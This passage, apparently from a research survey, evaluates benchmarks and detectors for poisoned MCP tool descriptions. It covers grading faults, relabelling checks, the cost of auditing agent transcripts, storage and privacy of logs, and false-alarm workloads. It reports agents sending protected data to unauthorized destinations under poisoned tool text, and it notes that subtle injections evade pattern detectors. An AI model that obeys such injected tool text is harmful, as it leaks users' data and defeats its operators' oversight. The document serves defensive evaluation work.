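Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple test for this fault. Let *B* be the record of what the agent did, *T* the label that says which version of the tool text it received, and *f* the grading rule. For any two labels *T₀* and *T₁*, a sound rule must satisfy

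*f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)*.

The researcher keeps the behaviour fixed, changes only the label and grades the run again. If the grade changes, the grading rule depends on the label. When Ahmed and Abbas switched off only the flag, 31 "attack success" grades changed.

They then wrote a new rule that does not use the label. It compares the calls the agent executed with the calls the task authorized, and checks whether protected data reached an unauthorized destination. The old rule had graded 70 of the 180 requests as successful attacks or attempted hijacks. Under the new rule, 58 of these were authorized, harmless completions: 22 former successes and 36 former hijack attempts. The complete results were:

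| Result under the new rule | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the authorized task | 89 |
| The agent failed the task but did nothing unauthorized | 3 |
| The agent made an unauthorized call without sending protected data | 1 |
| The agent sent protected data to an unauthorized destination | 3 |
| No interpretable result | 84 |

The three data transfers are real. Each occurred with poisoned tool text, and the same model completed only the authorized steps when given the clean text. But all three involved Qwen2.5-7B and came from two scenarios, so they show that such a transfer can happen but are too narrow a sample to estimate how often.

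The 84 requests without an interpretable result include all 45 sent to Mistral-7B, whose output did not work with the test software. Counting all 84 as resistance would make the models look safer than the evidence supports, while dropping them changes the rates. In the tasks that offered several tools, poisoned descriptions led to two data transfers in 56 requests (3.6%), or two in 30 interpretable requests (6.7%). Ahmed and Abbas report both denominators.

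The new rule still involves judgement. Two reviewers graded the 96 interpretable requests without knowing which version of the tool text each agent had received. Their grades matched each other on every request but differed from the rule's on four. They considered the unauthorized call in the table a successful attack, but it counts as an attempt under the rule.

The grading program passed all its software tests despite the original fault, because one of its test examples made the same mistaken assumption that a flag plus two tools meant an attack. The repeated runs did not reveal the fault either, since they reproduced the error exactly.

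### Checking other benchmarks

Ahmed and Abbas turned their experience into a chain of seven checks, and they advise researchers not to draw a conclusion if a check it depends on fails:

1. What text should differ between the clean and poisoned runs?
2. Which text did the software put in the request?
3. Did that text reach the model's context?
4. Which calls did the software execute, as opposed to those the model only proposed?
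5. Did those calls go beyond what the user had authorized?
6. Does the grade stay the same when only the label changes?
7. How many distinct tasks and requests lie behind the reported number of runs?

Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment does well on the fourth check, because they counted only calls that the framework sent. The third check is less straightforward, because 250 runs stopped at registration and four of the 45 scenarios concern mechanisms, such as streaming and notifications, that the poisoned descriptions mention but the test did not use. Those four scenarios can show whether a model acts on a claim about a notification, for example, but not whether an attack sent through one would work.

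Counting runs that ended in an error differently has little effect on the overall attack success rate, which stays between 22.4% and 24.9%. It matters more for Claude Fable 5, because a content filter refused many of its runs before the model produced any output. Its published rate of 0.4% excludes those runs. Counting every refusal as a successful attack would raise the rate to 13.5%. That would be unreasonable, but it shows how much a low rate can depend on how runs without a result are counted.

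Benchmarks for detectors need an equivalent of the sixth check. The tester can keep the request inside a text fixed and change only features that should not matter, such as formatting. The CASCADE detector failed this kind of check. Its error rates rose when its developers removed the standard wrappers from their test texts.

The mix of attacks in a benchmark can also change a detector's score. Munirathinam ran a set of pattern rules on three outside benchmarks with a total of 8,276 attacks, and the rules caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in them. The rates by type of attack were similar in each benchmark. The rules caught about 92% of texts that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections. At rates of 92% and 40%, the rules would score 66% on a benchmark split evenly between the two types and 87% on one with nine open attacks for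 every subtle one. For poisoned tool descriptions, which are often subtle, the detection rate for the same type of attack is more informative than the overall score.

Passing the relabelling test does not prove that a benchmark is valid. Ahmed and Abbas wrote a program that looks for faults like theirs, and it gave the expected result on all ten of its prepared checks. In one check the expected result was a miss, because the program doesn't detect a label that an earlier step has already turned into something that looks like a record of behaviour. A reviewer therefore needs the raw requests and calls, not just the processed data used for grading. Ahmed and Abbas's public files predate their corrected grading, so outsiders can't yet use those files to repeat that step.

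### Tokens and delay

Someone also has to read the record, and the reader may be another language model. The amount of text is large because a model retains nothing between requests. As *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) explains, the client has to send the tool catalogue again each time. The conversation so far goes with it. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, express the length of request number *N* as

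*L_N = S_N + H_N + p_N*,

where *S* is the system prompt, including the tool descriptions, *H* is the history of earlier turns, and *p* is the new user message or tool result.

They measured 820 completed tasks in which agents looked up the time, searched maps or used a web browser. The table shows four of the models they tested. The requests and cost per task are calculated from their published totals and averages.

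| Model | Requests per task | Input tokens per task | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.3 | 46,044 | 2,514 | $0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.8 | 89,604 | 544 | $0.008 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0 | 164,597 | 1,635 | $0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.2 | 875,887 | 1,576 | $0.18 |

The experiments date from May 2025, so the prices and models are old, but the proportions are still useful. Input made up about 95% of the tokens for Qwen3-30B and 98% or more for the other three models. An auditing model that read every request in full would process about as much input as the agent, so using the same model at the same price would roughly double the input cost.

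An auditor processes far fewer tokens if it reads the context only once, at the end. For example, if an agent's first request contains 20,000 tokens and each of the next nine contains 2,000 more than the one before, an auditor that reads all ten processes 290,000 tokens. The last request contains 38,000, or 13% of that total, and includes everything in the earlier ones if the host has removed nothing. But an auditor that waits for the last request can't catch an injection before the agent has acted on earlier ones. The last request may also lack the earlier version of a description that the server has changed, so the record still has to preserve each version.

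PolicyLayer found that tool definitions took up a median of 2,145 tokens per server across 5,253 MCP servers, though three popular servers together needed 24,116. Cursor reports that loading descriptions only when needed cut total tokens by 46.9% in runs that used MCP tools, which would also leave an auditor less to read. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

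The widely repeated estimates that MCP uses between 3 and 35 times as many tokens as command-line tools are less reliable. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* traces them to three practitioners' reports, none of which describes its conditions well enough for anyone to repeat the measurement. Ahmed and Abbas cite *ProMCP*, a 2026 study of token use and delay in MCP agents, as evidence that tool schemas add to both, but they do not give its figures.

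Caching can reduce the cost. Many providers charge less for the opening part of a request if it matches the opening of an earlier request. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) points out that a list of tool summaries qualifies as long as the tools do not change. The same discount could apply to an auditing model's prompt if it started with the stable descriptions. The paper's figures for cost and delay are projections, although its token counts are measured.

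An audit makes the agent wait if the review happens before each call, but not if it happens after the session. The runtime checks whose delays were measured added about 0.1 to 2 seconds, but they cover much less than the full context, so a complete review would probably take longer.

Saving the record is much faster than having a model read it. *MAP* (2026) describes a monitor that filters and logs queries to databases behind MCP servers. It made the median query 1.5% slower. The slowest 1% of queries took at least 0.7 milliseconds longer, which is negligible beside the seconds a model needs to respond. The slowdown was more noticeable on a busy server, where median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second. The monitor logs database activity, not the model's context, so a full record would involve more data.

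### Storage and private data

None of the studies cited here measures how much storage a full record needs, but their token counts allow a rough estimate. At about four characters per token, the average Claude 3.7 Sonnet task in Ding and colleagues' test would take up around 0.7 megabytes, and 10,000 of these tasks a day would produce about 7 gigabytes. Most of this is repetition, so a system that stored each description and message once, and used fingerprints to list what each request contained, would need much less. Images, long documents and coding sessions would increase the total.

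Private data is probably the harder problem, and the cited studies don't measure its cost either. A full record contains whatever the agent read, such as emails, customer files and passwords. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, it would have contained the stolen key. An attacker who broke into the archive could get what the agents had read over months. Ahmed and Abbas avoided this risk because they used only invented data.

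An operator can delete known secrets before saving the record, restrict who may read it and erase it after a set period. But a program that removes secrets will miss some, and a short retention period may end before anyone notices an attack. The operator could also replace sensitive items with their hashes, or fingerprints. An investigator could then confirm that a particular file had left the company but could not search the record for an unknown instruction. Hashes also give weak protection to short items such as phone numbers, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

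Tool descriptions are rarely private, since the provider wrote them for every user. An operator worried about storing personal data can keep the full descriptions for a long time and delete messages and tool results sooner. An investigator could then still find a poisoned description months later.

### Human review and false alarms

People still have to judge the difficult cases. Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, but neither they nor Ahmed and Abbas report how many hours their reviews took. An operator's workload depends mainly on how many alarms the detectors raise, and the operator can predict that number from the detectors' published error rates.

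The earlier example of 1,000 tools, which assumes that 10 (1%) are poisoned, gives a rough idea of the workload for three detectors. The rates for code comparison (with Qwen3-14B) and PromptArmor come from Song and colleagues' 503 tools. The pattern scanner's rates come from Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios and 125 harmless descriptions, so its row is not strictly comparable with the other two.

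| Detector | Poisoned tools caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comparison | about 10 | about 126 | 7% |
| Pattern scanner | about 4 | about 71 | 6% |
| PromptArmor | about 4 | about 16 | 20% |

The last column follows from a general formula. If *s* is the share of tools that are poisoned,

*share of alarms that are correct = s(1 − FNR) / [s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR]*,

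where FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. For code comparison this gives 0.01 × 0.965 / (0.01 × 0.965 + 0.99 × 0.127), or about 7%. If 5% of the tools were poisoned, the same detector's alarms would be correct 29% of the time.

If we further assume that a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, code comparison would take about 23 hours of review, the pattern scanner about 13 and PromptArmor just over three. But PromptArmor would leave about six of the ten poisoned tools in use. Code comparison would find nearly all of those six for about 19 more hours of work, or a little over three hours per additional poisoned tool. That could be worth the time for an organization whose agents handle payments or customer data. The pattern scanner costs almost nothing to run, but it is hard to justify on these figures because it catches about as many poisoned tools as PromptArmor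 and raises more than four times as many false alarms.

These estimates are imprecise because PromptArmor's false positive rate comes from just two errors among 126 harmless tools. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.6%, or from 2 to 56 false alarms in this example. An organization can narrow the range by running the detector on tools it already trusts and counting the alarms.

Once a tool is in use, a full record can shorten the review of each alarm. The reviewer can look up whether the flagged description ever reached a model and what the agent did next. If no client loaded the description, the reviewer can remove the tool without investigating further. If agents read it, the record shows which sessions to examine.
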